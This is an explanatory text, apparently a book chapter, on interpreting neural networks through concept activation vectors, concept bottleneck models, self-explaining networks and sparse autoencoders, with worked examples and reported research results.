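If a network represents properties as directions instead of single units, examples of a property can be used to find its direction. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher can collect pictures of striped things, find the direction in which stripes move the activations, and check how the zebra score changes along it. Kim and colleagues proposed this method because individual pixels and units are hard to interpret, and called it testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

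Kim and colleagues describe the problem with two vector spaces. The first has an axis for each number in the model, such as the brightness of a pixel or the activation of a unit, so every photograph is a point in it. People think in a second space, whose axes are concepts such as stripes, and nobody has a complete list of them. An interpretation is a map from the first space to the second. If the map is linear, each concept's value is a weighted sum of the model's numbers. They accept that the map may leave parts of the model unexplained and can't include every human concept.

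The map between a model's representation and human concepts is trivial for a hospital's risk table, because the model's axis for age is what a doctor calls age. Nobody can write this map by hand for a network that reads pixels, so TCAV estimates it from examples, one concept at a time.

### From striped pictures to a score

An analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine per concept in one test. "Striped" doesn't have to be one of the network's labels. The analyst runs the network on both sets and records the activations of one chosen layer.

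The next step is to train a linear classifier, such as a logistic regression, to tell the striped pictures from the random ones by their activations. Its coefficients, one for each activation, form the concept activation vector (CAV). This vector is at right angles to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped side. The classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows whether the layer contains information about stripes. In the networks Kim and colleagues studied, classifiers separated colours easily in every layer, but were more accurate for objects in later layers.

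A layer can contain information about stripes that the network never uses to recognise zebras. To test whether the network uses this information, the analyst takes a photograph of a zebra and computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. The dot product of this gradient and the CAV measures how sensitive the score is to stripes for that photograph.

Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. The sensitivity is

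0.4 × 0.6 + (−0.1) × 0.8 = 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16

so moving the activations by 0.1 in the striped direction would raise the zebra score by about 0.016. For another zebra, the gradient might be (0.1, −0.2), and the sensitivity would then be 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 are positive, the score is 0.8. The score describes a whole class, whereas a saliency map describes one photograph. But the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so 0.8 can come from large or tiny effects.

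The choice of layer affects what the score can measure. If the analyst chooses the activations that feed a classifier's final logistic regression, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the sensitivity is the same for every zebra and the score is always 0 or 1.

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, with new random pictures each time. A concept with no consistent effect should score about 0.5, so they use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Li's textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* describes a variant that compares the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random pictures. Its example uses Inception v3 and 50 pictures per set, and "striped" and "zigzagged" pass the test for zebras while "dotted" fails.

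An analyst can also replace the random pictures with examples of related concepts. For example, a classifier trained to separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones gives a CAV that represents what distinguishes stripes from the other patterns and omits much of what all textures share.

### Fire engines, aprons and eye disease

Many results for GoogLeNet and Inception v3 were as expected. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" was more important than the other concepts tested, which fits an earlier finding that a synthetic image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

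Other results pointed to biases in the networks. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and a concept for one race was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The networks' labels didn't include sex or race, and Kim and colleagues defined these concepts using pictures from other collections.

Kim and colleagues also made a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because of the executives' suits and ties. A CAV for "female" could similarly include clothes or settings common in pictures of women. The apron result therefore shows that the network responds to something in those pictures, which may not be the women's sex.

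There was stronger evidence from the photographs with captions, where the TCAV scores closely matched the known answer.

In the medical test, a network graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The grades ran from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced). Doctors grade these photographs by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant sign.

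For level 1, the scores did not match the doctors' rules. A sign more typical of level 2 also had a fairly high score. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, so the score was consistent with this error. The doctor advising the team said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance at level 1.

Doctors could also object to a specific part of the pneumonia model, the asthma rule. The pneumonia team could repair its logistic regression by changing one coefficient. But a CAV only measures the network, so acting on this doctor's advice would have meant changing the network in some other way.

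### Noise in the classifier's weights

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a list of coefficients from a linear classifier, so anyone who uses it as the direction of a concept can make the same mistakes as someone interpreting the coefficients of a credit model. One such mistake is to treat a suppressor variable as related to the concept, when it gets weight only because it cancels noise.

Suppose one unit's activation is the amount of stripes plus the amount of bright light, and a second unit's activation is the amount of bright light alone. As with the bank's balance and payday features, the best weights are proportional to (1, −1), so the CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to a photograph raises only the first activation, so the true direction of the concept is (1, 0).

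The difference can reverse the sign of the result. If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.2, 0.5), adding stripes raises the score with a sensitivity of 0.2. The classifier's CAV gives 0.71 × 0.2 − 0.71 × 0.5 = −0.21, so an analyst would conclude that stripes lower the score.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a pattern-based CAV to correct this. It is the covariance of each activation with the concept label, divided by the variance of the label. This is the activation pattern from brain research, with the label in place of the classifier's output. For a yes-or-no label, it points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it. In the example, if light is equally common in both sets of pictures, it cancels out, and the CAV points in the correct direction, (1, 0).

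The pattern also avoids the problem of units of measurement. Multiplying a unit's activations by 1,000 makes its coefficient in an unpenalised logistic regression 1,000 times smaller, just as switching from kilograms to grams does for body weight. The classifier's CAV then gives that unit less weight, even though a change in the concept now changes the unit's activation by 1,000 times as much. The unit's entry in the pattern-based CAV grows with the activations, as it should. Analysts can instead rescale the activations before training the classifier, but Pahde and colleagues report that analysts often skip this step.

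To test both kinds of CAV, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into images, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and recorded how the activations changed, which gave them a true direction to compare the CAVs against. In VGG16, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction in every convolutional layer on all three datasets. The classifiers were better at detecting whether an image contained the concept, the task they were trained for.

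They also computed TCAV scores for networks that had to use a known concept. Each of ten kinds of artificial bird had one defining part, such as its wings or beak, and the other parts were random. The score for the defining part should be far from 0.5, and with pattern-based CAVs it was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. Ordinary CAVs did as well in one network but gave scores closer to 0.5 in the other two. In VGG16, noise in the CAV for one type of wing made the sensitivity negative on an example image.

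A more accurate direction also helps to correct a network that relies on an unwanted concept. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on the square of the sensitivity to such a concept, which is roughly like pulling a coefficient towards zero. One network, ResNet18, had learned to use a timestamp as a sign of melanoma, and its accuracy was 54% when every test image had a timestamp. Retraining raised this to 60% with the best of the ordinary CAVs and to 73% with the pattern-based one. However, retraining with the pattern-based CAV also lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%.

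### Scores that vary between runs

Two analysts who use the same network and the same striped pictures can still get different scores, because they draw different random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that one run might give 0.7 and another 0.5.

They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in inverse proportion to the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many reduces it to a tenth. Experiments with images, text and tables matched this result. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling after a certain point.

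The likely reason is that the score depends on the sign of each photograph's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is zero, a small error in the CAV makes the measured value slightly positive or slightly negative. A better CAV makes the error smaller, but the sign is still random. Because the same CAV applies to every photograph, many borderline cases can change sign together and move the score.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, as Kim and colleagues did. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue for a single CAV trained on all the pictures. They replace each yes-or-no vote with

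Φ(α × sensitivity)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α controls its steepness. With α = 10, a sensitivity of 0.16 counts as 0.95, while sensitivities of 0.001 and −0.001 count as 0.504 and 0.496. Under the original rule, these three would count as 1, 1 and 0.

Schnoor and colleagues prove that, if the data are normally distributed, a suitable α gives the same average score as several runs, with no more variance. The graded vote also restores some information about the size of the effect. Neither remedy makes the CAV's direction more accurate, so a stable score can still be wrong.

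### Scores that vary between layers

An analyst who averages over runs still has to choose which layer to use. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) prove in *Explaining Explainability* that a step along a CAV in one layer can have exactly the same effect as a step along a CAV in a later layer, for every image, only if the computation between the two layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. A real network is unlikely to meet this condition, so CAVs from two layers generally measure somewhat different things, even if both came from the same striped pictures.

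In a network trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Classifiers could detect shapes with more than 93% accuracy in each layer, so the network had encoded the concept in both. It was uncommon for layers to split evenly like this over the direction of the effect, which happened for 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in this network and 2.1% in a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

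*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores for zebras varied across the layers of three networks. The table gives the average score for each concept, with the standard deviation across layers in brackets.

| Network | Striped | Zigzagged | Dotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.22) |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.47 (0.06) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.48 (0.13) |

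On average, stripes scored higher than dots in all three networks, but zigzags did about as well as stripes in two of them. In GoogLeNet's layer 4e, which contains the unit that responds to cats and cars, all three concepts scored high. Someone who tested only that layer would conclude that dots help the network recognise zebras.

A method by He and colleagues combines the CAVs from all the layers into one and converts it back into a direction for each layer. This reduced the standard deviation of the score for dots across GoogLeNet's layers from 0.22 to 0.02. But the training procedure directly penalises differences between the layers' scores, so their agreement isn't evidence that the new scores are more accurate. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and treating disagreement between them as a reason for caution.

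A concept's position in the image can matter too. A convolutional layer has separate activations for each position, and a CAV usually has a separate coefficient for each activation. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues used such CAVs to test a network that had to recognise "striped triangles on the left". CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random CAVs.

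### Concepts that occur together

Collinearity makes it hard to divide importance between concepts, just as it made it hard to divide weight between two kinds of income. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks to recognise striped triangles, a class that doesn't depend on colour. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When they changed the training pictures so that only triangles were red, "red" also had a high score.

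The second network probably didn't use red, since it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become more alike, so the score for "red" partly reflected the importance of triangles. Concepts that never occur together can also affect each other. Each shape in these pictures had only one colour, so the CAV for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

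The comparison images also affect what a CAV means. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs on a melanoma-detection network for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. When the comparison images were random, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time, so some of these CAVs were hardly better than random directions. Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% when the comparison images were ones without the sign. Rulers and dark corners were much easier to detect, with 80% to 90% accuracy.

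Pattern-based CAVs remove noise only if it is unrelated to the concept. Suppose most photographs with a plaster show harmless moles, while most without one show melanomas. The difference between the two averages then includes the difference between moles and melanomas. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* therefore recommends taking all the photographs from one class, such as harmless moles. This works for a suspected shortcut if the class contains enough images with and without it.

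### Sharing out the variation in a layer

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures arise because analysts score each concept separately. It proposes considering all the concepts together and measuring how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains, given the others and the outcome.

Suppose sex explains 20% of the variation by itself and income explains 8%, but together they explain only 21%. Scoring them separately would give income 8%. The new method, ICON, gives sex 20% if sex comes first, and gives income only the 1% it adds. It reports the other 79% as unexplained.

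ICON orders the concepts by finding the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations that vary together most strongly. Within this pair, it credits the concept with the largest weight first, then credits each later concept only for what it adds. ICON then removes the pair from the data and looks for the next one. It also credits the outcome, such as the diagnosis, in the same way alongside the concepts, so a concept that merely accompanies a disease gets little credit.

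Rane and colleagues acknowledge that assigning shared variation to the strongest concept is a convention, because the data can't determine which concept it belongs to. The rule reduces false alarms, but it could miss a concept that the network uses if a closely correlated concept has a larger weight.

They first tested ICON on artificial images, where they could control every cause. Of 100 candidate concepts, 15 influenced the images, so the other 85 had a true importance of zero. They trained 90 networks and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (completely wrong). In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an older statistical measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

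One of the seven was the linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts a concept from a layer's activations. Its accuracy is used as the measure of the concept's importance. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's score for the irrelevant concept became 8 to 12 times as large, while ICON's score hardly changed.

The comparison somewhat favours ICON, because the researchers define true importance as a share of a layer's variation, which ICON is designed to estimate. They note that part of the error for probes and CAVs comes from the difference in scale, but this difference doesn't explain why the probe's scores for irrelevant concepts rise with the correlation.

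### A microscope lens the network had never seen

The second test used skin-cancer networks. Some photographs of skin lesions show the dark circular edge of a microscope lens. Rane and colleagues trained a network only on images without this edge, then inserted artificial lens edges into some of the test images of melanoma. They varied the number of altered images so that the correlation between the lens edge and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network had never seen a lens edge in training, so it couldn't have learned to use one as a sign of melanoma.

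They did the same with a timestamp, using a network that had learned the lens as a shortcut but had never seen a timestamp, and varied how often the timestamp appeared together with the lens. The table shows each method's importance score for the unseen artefact, measured near the network's output, as a share of the method's total for nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. Equal shares would be 5.6% each.

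| Method | Lens | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | below 1% | below 1% |
| Linear probe | up to 12%, rising with the correlation | rises with the correlation |
| Ordinary CAV | high, with no steady trend | between 0.5% and 11% |
| Pattern-based CAV | high, with no steady trend | about 9% |

A network can react to something it has never seen, so the true effect of the lens on its output may not be exactly zero. But the network was the same in every lens test, so if a method's score rises when the analyst puts the lens on more of the melanoma images, the score partly reflects the test images. The scores from pattern-based CAVs also rose this way, even though these CAVs had corrected for unrelated noise.

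ICON did respond when the shortcut was real. The researchers trained ten networks on data in which 0% to 90% of the melanoma images had the lens, and tested them all on the same photographs. As that percentage increased, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

A study of brain scans gave ICON some independent support. A network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. A probe also ranked sex highly, but gave importance to body mass index and past addiction too. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, which suggests that most of its improvement over guessing had depended on sex.

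Like CAVs and probes, ICON relies on the assumption that a network represents concepts linearly. If a concept is represented in another way, ICON may underestimate its importance and count the remainder as unexplained. The unexplained share was about 80% or more in the hidden layers of the skin-cancer networks, so the 18 named items covered only a small part of what those layers contained. Rane and colleagues also stress that ICON measures only associations, and they recommend checking its findings with further tests, such as retraining.

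### Concepts that nobody has thought of

A table of coefficients lists every feature in the model, including those the reader didn't expect to matter. The pneumonia team found the asthma rule without looking for it. TCAV scores only the concepts that someone supplies, so an analyst who never thinks of hospital tags won't collect pictures of them or get a score for them.

Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments with planted shortcuts and concluded that concept scores and saliency maps were both ineffective when the user didn't know which shortcut to look for.

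Kim and colleagues left the automatic discovery of concepts to future work. Li describes a later method, ACE, which cuts the images of a class into segments and groups similar segments. Each group then serves as the set of examples for a concept. ConEx, Elisha and colleagues' method for naming highlighted regions, also discovers concepts for each class automatically. It computes each concept's CAV as a difference between averages, as Pahde and colleagues do for yes-or-no labels.

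*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) finds the directions with a sparse autoencoder and uses them to explain why a network treats two images as similar. The method assumes that weighted sums of CAVs can reproduce the network's activations, so it may miss abstract concepts or relations between objects. Some of its most prominent concepts were backgrounds that appeared in many images.

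With automatic discovery, nobody has to guess a concept in advance, but a person still has to recognise what the examples have in common. As with saliency maps, this may be unclear, and a method that groups image segments could easily miss a property of the whole image.

ICON can't find new concepts either, but its unexplained share can be a sign that the list of concepts may be incomplete. In another network that estimated people's ages from brain scans, 30 candidate concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variation in the final prediction unexplained. Some of that may come from a concept missing from the list and some from concepts that the network represents nonlinearly, but ICON doesn't yet separate the two.

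## Birds described by attributes, and coefficients on named features again

Researchers use concept activation vectors to study networks that are already trained. They can instead build a network whose last step is a logistic regression on named features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, using 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. People had labelled the photographs with attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the researchers used 112 of these, each coded as yes or no.

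The model has two parts:

attributes = g(pixels)

species = f(attributes)

Here g is a deep image network that predicts the 112 attributes, and f turns them into a score for each species. The attributes form a bottleneck because f receives nothing else from the photograph. In the bird model, f is a single linear layer, so it is a logistic regression with 112 × 200 = 22,400 coefficients. These coefficients are the same for every photograph. The model needs attribute labels only during training.

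### A species score from three attributes

Suppose a model has to choose between two red birds, a cardinal and a summer tanager, using only three attributes. The intercept is 0 for the cardinal and 3 for the tanager. These numbers are invented, and the predicted values are for one photograph.

| Attribute | Predicted value | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wings | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
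| Cone-shaped beak | 0.2 | 3 | −1 |
| Crest | 0.7 | 2 | −1 |

The scores are

cardinal: 0 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.8

tanager: 3 + 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.7 = 3.9

so the model narrowly prefers the tanager and gives the cardinal a probability of 48%. A birdwatcher who looks at the photograph and sees a cone-shaped beak can change 0.2 to 1. The scores become 6.2 and 3.1, and the probability of a cardinal rises to 96%.

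The birdwatcher can also check the weights against a field guide. Red wings have the same weight for both species, so they don't help tell the two apart. The beak and the crest have higher weights for the cardinal.

### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues trained the model in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true attributes and only meets predicted ones after training. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

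species loss + λ × attribute loss

where λ sets how much the attributes count. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with no reason to predict attributes at all.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The researchers had to recover the attributes from the ordinary network afterwards by training linear classifiers on its activations, much as an analyst does to find a concept activation vector. These classifiers made almost three times as many mistakes about attributes as the bottleneck models.

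The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knee X-rays, where the task was to grade the severity of arthritis. The joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network. Their ten features were signs such as bone spurs, which radiologists use directly to assign the grade. The bird attributes may leave out more of what distinguishes the species.

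Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting mistakes by replacing predicted attributes with the labelled ones. On the X-rays, correcting two signs reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy didn't improve much until they had made several such corrections. Independently trained models benefited most, probably because their final layer had learned from true values.

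The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They had cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled that way. "Correcting" an attribute could therefore give the model the value typical of the right species instead of what the photograph shows.

One of the X-ray models got slightly worse when it received the true signs. Its training had put little weight on predicting them, and its "bone spur" value had come to mean something other than a bone spur.

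### A weight on wing colour that isn't about wings

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this problem, known as leakage, as a concept layer passing on information about the outcome that the concept labels don't contain. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces it to the use of real-valued predictions instead of yes-or-no ones.

Suppose the network gives "red wings" a value of 0.9 for every cardinal and 0.8 for every tanager. Both values count as a correct yes. But the final layer can compute

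log-odds of a cardinal = 60 × (red wings) − 51

which is 3 for cardinals and −3 for tanagers, or odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right species each time. Someone who reads the weight of 60 will conclude that red wings are overwhelming evidence for a cardinal, although both birds have them. The weight is really on a small difference between 0.9 and 0.8, which may come from the beak, the background or anything else in the photograph.

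*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used after-the-fact explanation methods to find out what the attribute predictions depended on. It concluded that the predictions didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Some of this evidence came from saliency maps, which can also mislead.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, ran a more direct test on the same bird photographs. They gave classifiers only the attributes that a person had recorded for each photograph, not the photograph itself. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck model, which supposedly relies on the same attributes, was right 72.6% of the time. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because only one online worker had labelled each photograph and a network might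 detect finer differences than yes-or-no labels can record.

Much of the extra information seems to come from the majority vote. The cleaned-up labels agree with what people recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The bottleneck model matched 95% of the cleaned-up labels, which requires predicting some attributes that aren't visible in the photograph. A network can do this by recognising the species first and then giving its typical attributes, which reverses the order the model is supposed to follow.

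Saralajew and colleagues also trained versions of g that scored each attribute from a small patch of the image. A linear classifier that identified the species from the attribute scores alone was 72% accurate when g could use the whole image, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Part of this drop occurred because small patches also made the attribute predictions worse.

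A model limited to small patches could still use the wrong one. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel version on the cleaned-up labels, its scores for body attributes peaked near the body only 18% of the time. It often used the head instead, which is so distinctive that it can reveal the species and therefore every attribute on the list. Training on the labels for individual photographs raised the figure to 46%.

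They then blurred the part of the bird that an attribute referred to. In a concept embedding model, a later design that represents each attribute with a list of numbers, the attribute's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. A birdwatcher looking at the scores would have had little sign that anything was missing, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases.

### Stopping leakage, or living with it

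Rounding each prediction to yes or no removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but when the audit did this, the accuracy of predicting species from the bottleneck model's attributes fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With 112 attributes, yes-or-no values alone can identify a species. Rounding lowered accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%, when the models had trained on labels for individual photographs.

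*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. The first retrains the model after shuffling the attribute labels, so that each photograph has another's attributes. The labels then carry no information about the photograph or its species, so a model that still recognises species must be passing that information through some other way. The second test replaces the model's predicted attributes with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something else in its predictions.

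The paper's own model, which represents how attributes depend on one another, showed no leakage in either test. A competing model whose final layer takes continuous values as input leaked strongly. But the second test could miss leakage with the cleaned-up bird labels, because the true attributes alone can identify the species and could keep accuracy high.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports how much more a predicted concept reveals about the outcome than its true value does. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052, while a model called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so there was little reason for its concepts to carry extra information.

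*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird attributes, a model designed to avoid leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Adding 500 unnamed activations beside the attributes raised this to 73.3%. To keep the model using the named attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga penalized it for getting the species wrong when the true attributes were filled in. People could then improve its predictions by correcting the attributes.

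Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the final coefficients of the leaky and non-leaky models. On average, 4.3 of the five features with the largest weights for each species were the same in both. Two non-leaky models with different random starts shared 4.5, so the leaky model appeared to use the attributes in much the same way. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This comparison covers only the top of the list. The 500 unnamed activations raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so together they must matter a great deal, even if few have a large weight. A reader who sees five sensible attributes could easily think they explain most of the prediction.

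Even without leakage, the coefficients explain only the second half of the model. They show how much "red wings" counts towards classifying a bird as a cardinal, but the network that detects red wings in the pixels is as hard to interpret as any other.

Named attributes can still make that network more robust. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so the background was a less reliable clue to attributes than to species. The bottleneck models still made far more mistakes than on ordinary photographs, which suggests that their attribute predictions relied partly on the background.

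### Coefficients that depend on the photograph

Bottleneck models need a list of attributes and thousands of labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, designed a network that learns both its concepts and their coefficients:

f(x) = θ1(x)h1(x) + θ2(x)h2(x) + ...

Each h measures how strongly a concept is present in the input x, and each θ is that concept's coefficient. Unlike the coefficients of a logistic regression, the θs can change from one photograph to the next.

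Without further restrictions, such a model is no easier to understand than any other deep network. The network that explained each handwritten digit with a single pixel had this problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalize coefficients that differ from the actual effect of a small change in the concepts.

Suppose a model with one concept, h, computes f = h² and presents this as θ × h, with θ = h. At h = 3 the coefficient is 3, so a reader would expect increasing h by 0.01 to raise the output by 0.03. The output rises by about 0.06, because the slope of h² there is 6. The penalty discourages this mismatch, but in a smooth model with one concept, the coefficient can match the slope everywhere only if it is constant, which makes the model linear again. Engineers therefore have to choose how much flexibility to give up for more reliable coefficients.

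The network learns concepts from which it can reconstruct the input, and people interpret each concept by looking at the images that activate it most. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. A concept like this is easier to understand than a pixel, but its label is still a person's guess.

Learned concepts also may not be the ones specialists use. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the radiologists' signs from a self-explaining network, the typical error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network and higher than the bottleneck models' errors of about 0.53.

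### A short list of ordinary units

Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replace only the last layer of a network. They use the activations before that layer as features and fit a new logistic regression with an elastic net penalty, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. A person can then examine the few features with nonzero coefficients for each label.

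The networks stayed accurate with far fewer coefficients, so a short list can work much better for deep units than it did for pixels. The explanation is also part of the new model's calculation, unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation fitted to one photograph.

The unit that responds to both cats and cars would be just as ambiguous on a list of 20 units as on a list of 2,048. A unit missing from the list may still be relevant to the label, as with correlated features in a credit model.

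### Readable models or explanations afterwards

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should build readable models from the start when the stakes are high. A separate explanation can't match the original model in every case, she writes, because if it did, the original would be unnecessary. If a simple explanation agrees with a model for 90% of loan applicants, it gives a false account of the model for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell which group they are in.

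Rudin also argues that readable models can be at least as accurate as complicated ones, especially when the features already have meanings. The pneumonia data support her, since an additive model with readable curves did slightly better than two much more complicated methods. For images, her group built networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also prefer models designed to explain themselves, but they accept the practical reply that explaining a model after training may be the only option when the model already exists. For example, a hospital that has bought a network may not have the data to retrain it.

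An explanation can also be useful without imitating the whole model. Changing the watermark on an X-ray and running the network again can correctly show whether the watermark affects the output, even if it shows nothing else about the network. Rudin's 90% argument applies to simple models that stand in for complicated ones, and is weaker against a direct test like this.

The bird audit weakens the case for readable models in a different way. A bottleneck model has named features by design, but the names can misdescribe what the network uses. For photographs, a readable model therefore needs the same kind of testing as an explanation added later.

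### Features learned without labels

Nobody has a list of all the concepts that a large language model might use, so nobody can label examples of them in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn the list from the model's activations. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, Ah + a)

reconstruction of h = Bz + b

where A, B, a and b are learned. The list z usually has many more entries than h. Each entry is a feature, and each feature has a direction in B. Adding up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value, gives back approximately the original activations. In its basic form, training minimises

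squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations while keeping most features at zero.

The second term is needed because many sets of feature values can produce the same activations. In the earlier example with two units and three properties, a cat gave activations of (1, 0). Values of 1, 0 and 0 for cat, car and piano reproduce these, but so do values of 2, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The penalty is λ for the first set and 4λ for the second, so training pushes the values toward the first, in which only cat is nonzero.

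The features come out of training without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts that most activate each feature and writes a label for it. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several known problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features and dictionaries that change with the random seed. Two analysts could therefore get different lists of features from the same procedure and model, even before computing any coefficients.

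Once these features have labels, a logistic regression on them looks like a hospital's risk table again. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a regression also makes better predictions. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and ran the texts through the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose up to 128 dictionary features whose average values differed most between the two answers, and trained a logistic regression on them with a lasso penalty.

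They imagined an analyst who tries five standard methods, including logistic regression, on the original activations and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then let the analyst try the dictionary features too. With plenty of training data, the analyst chose the dictionary features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC on new texts fell slightly.

The researchers expected dictionaries to help more when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled, but they found no meaningful improvement in any of these settings. In eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, logistic regression on the original activations often did better.

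A dictionary feature is computed from the activations, so it can't contain information that they lack. It could only have helped by arranging the activations' information more conveniently.

The labels did make it possible to inspect the coefficients. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one of the eight chosen features had a label about mentions of living rooms, and another had one about materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by how relevant their labels seemed. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024, and the same procedure raised it by 0.052 in a second task. A third task seemed to need all eight features.

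However, Kantamneni and colleagues got many of the same insights into their data from simpler methods, including which examples were mislabelled. They don't rule out that dictionaries are useful for other purposes.

### Where the laboratories stood in late 2026

Results like these came as large laboratories were changing their plans. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and seven colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and would instead try to solve specific safety problems and measure its progress on them.

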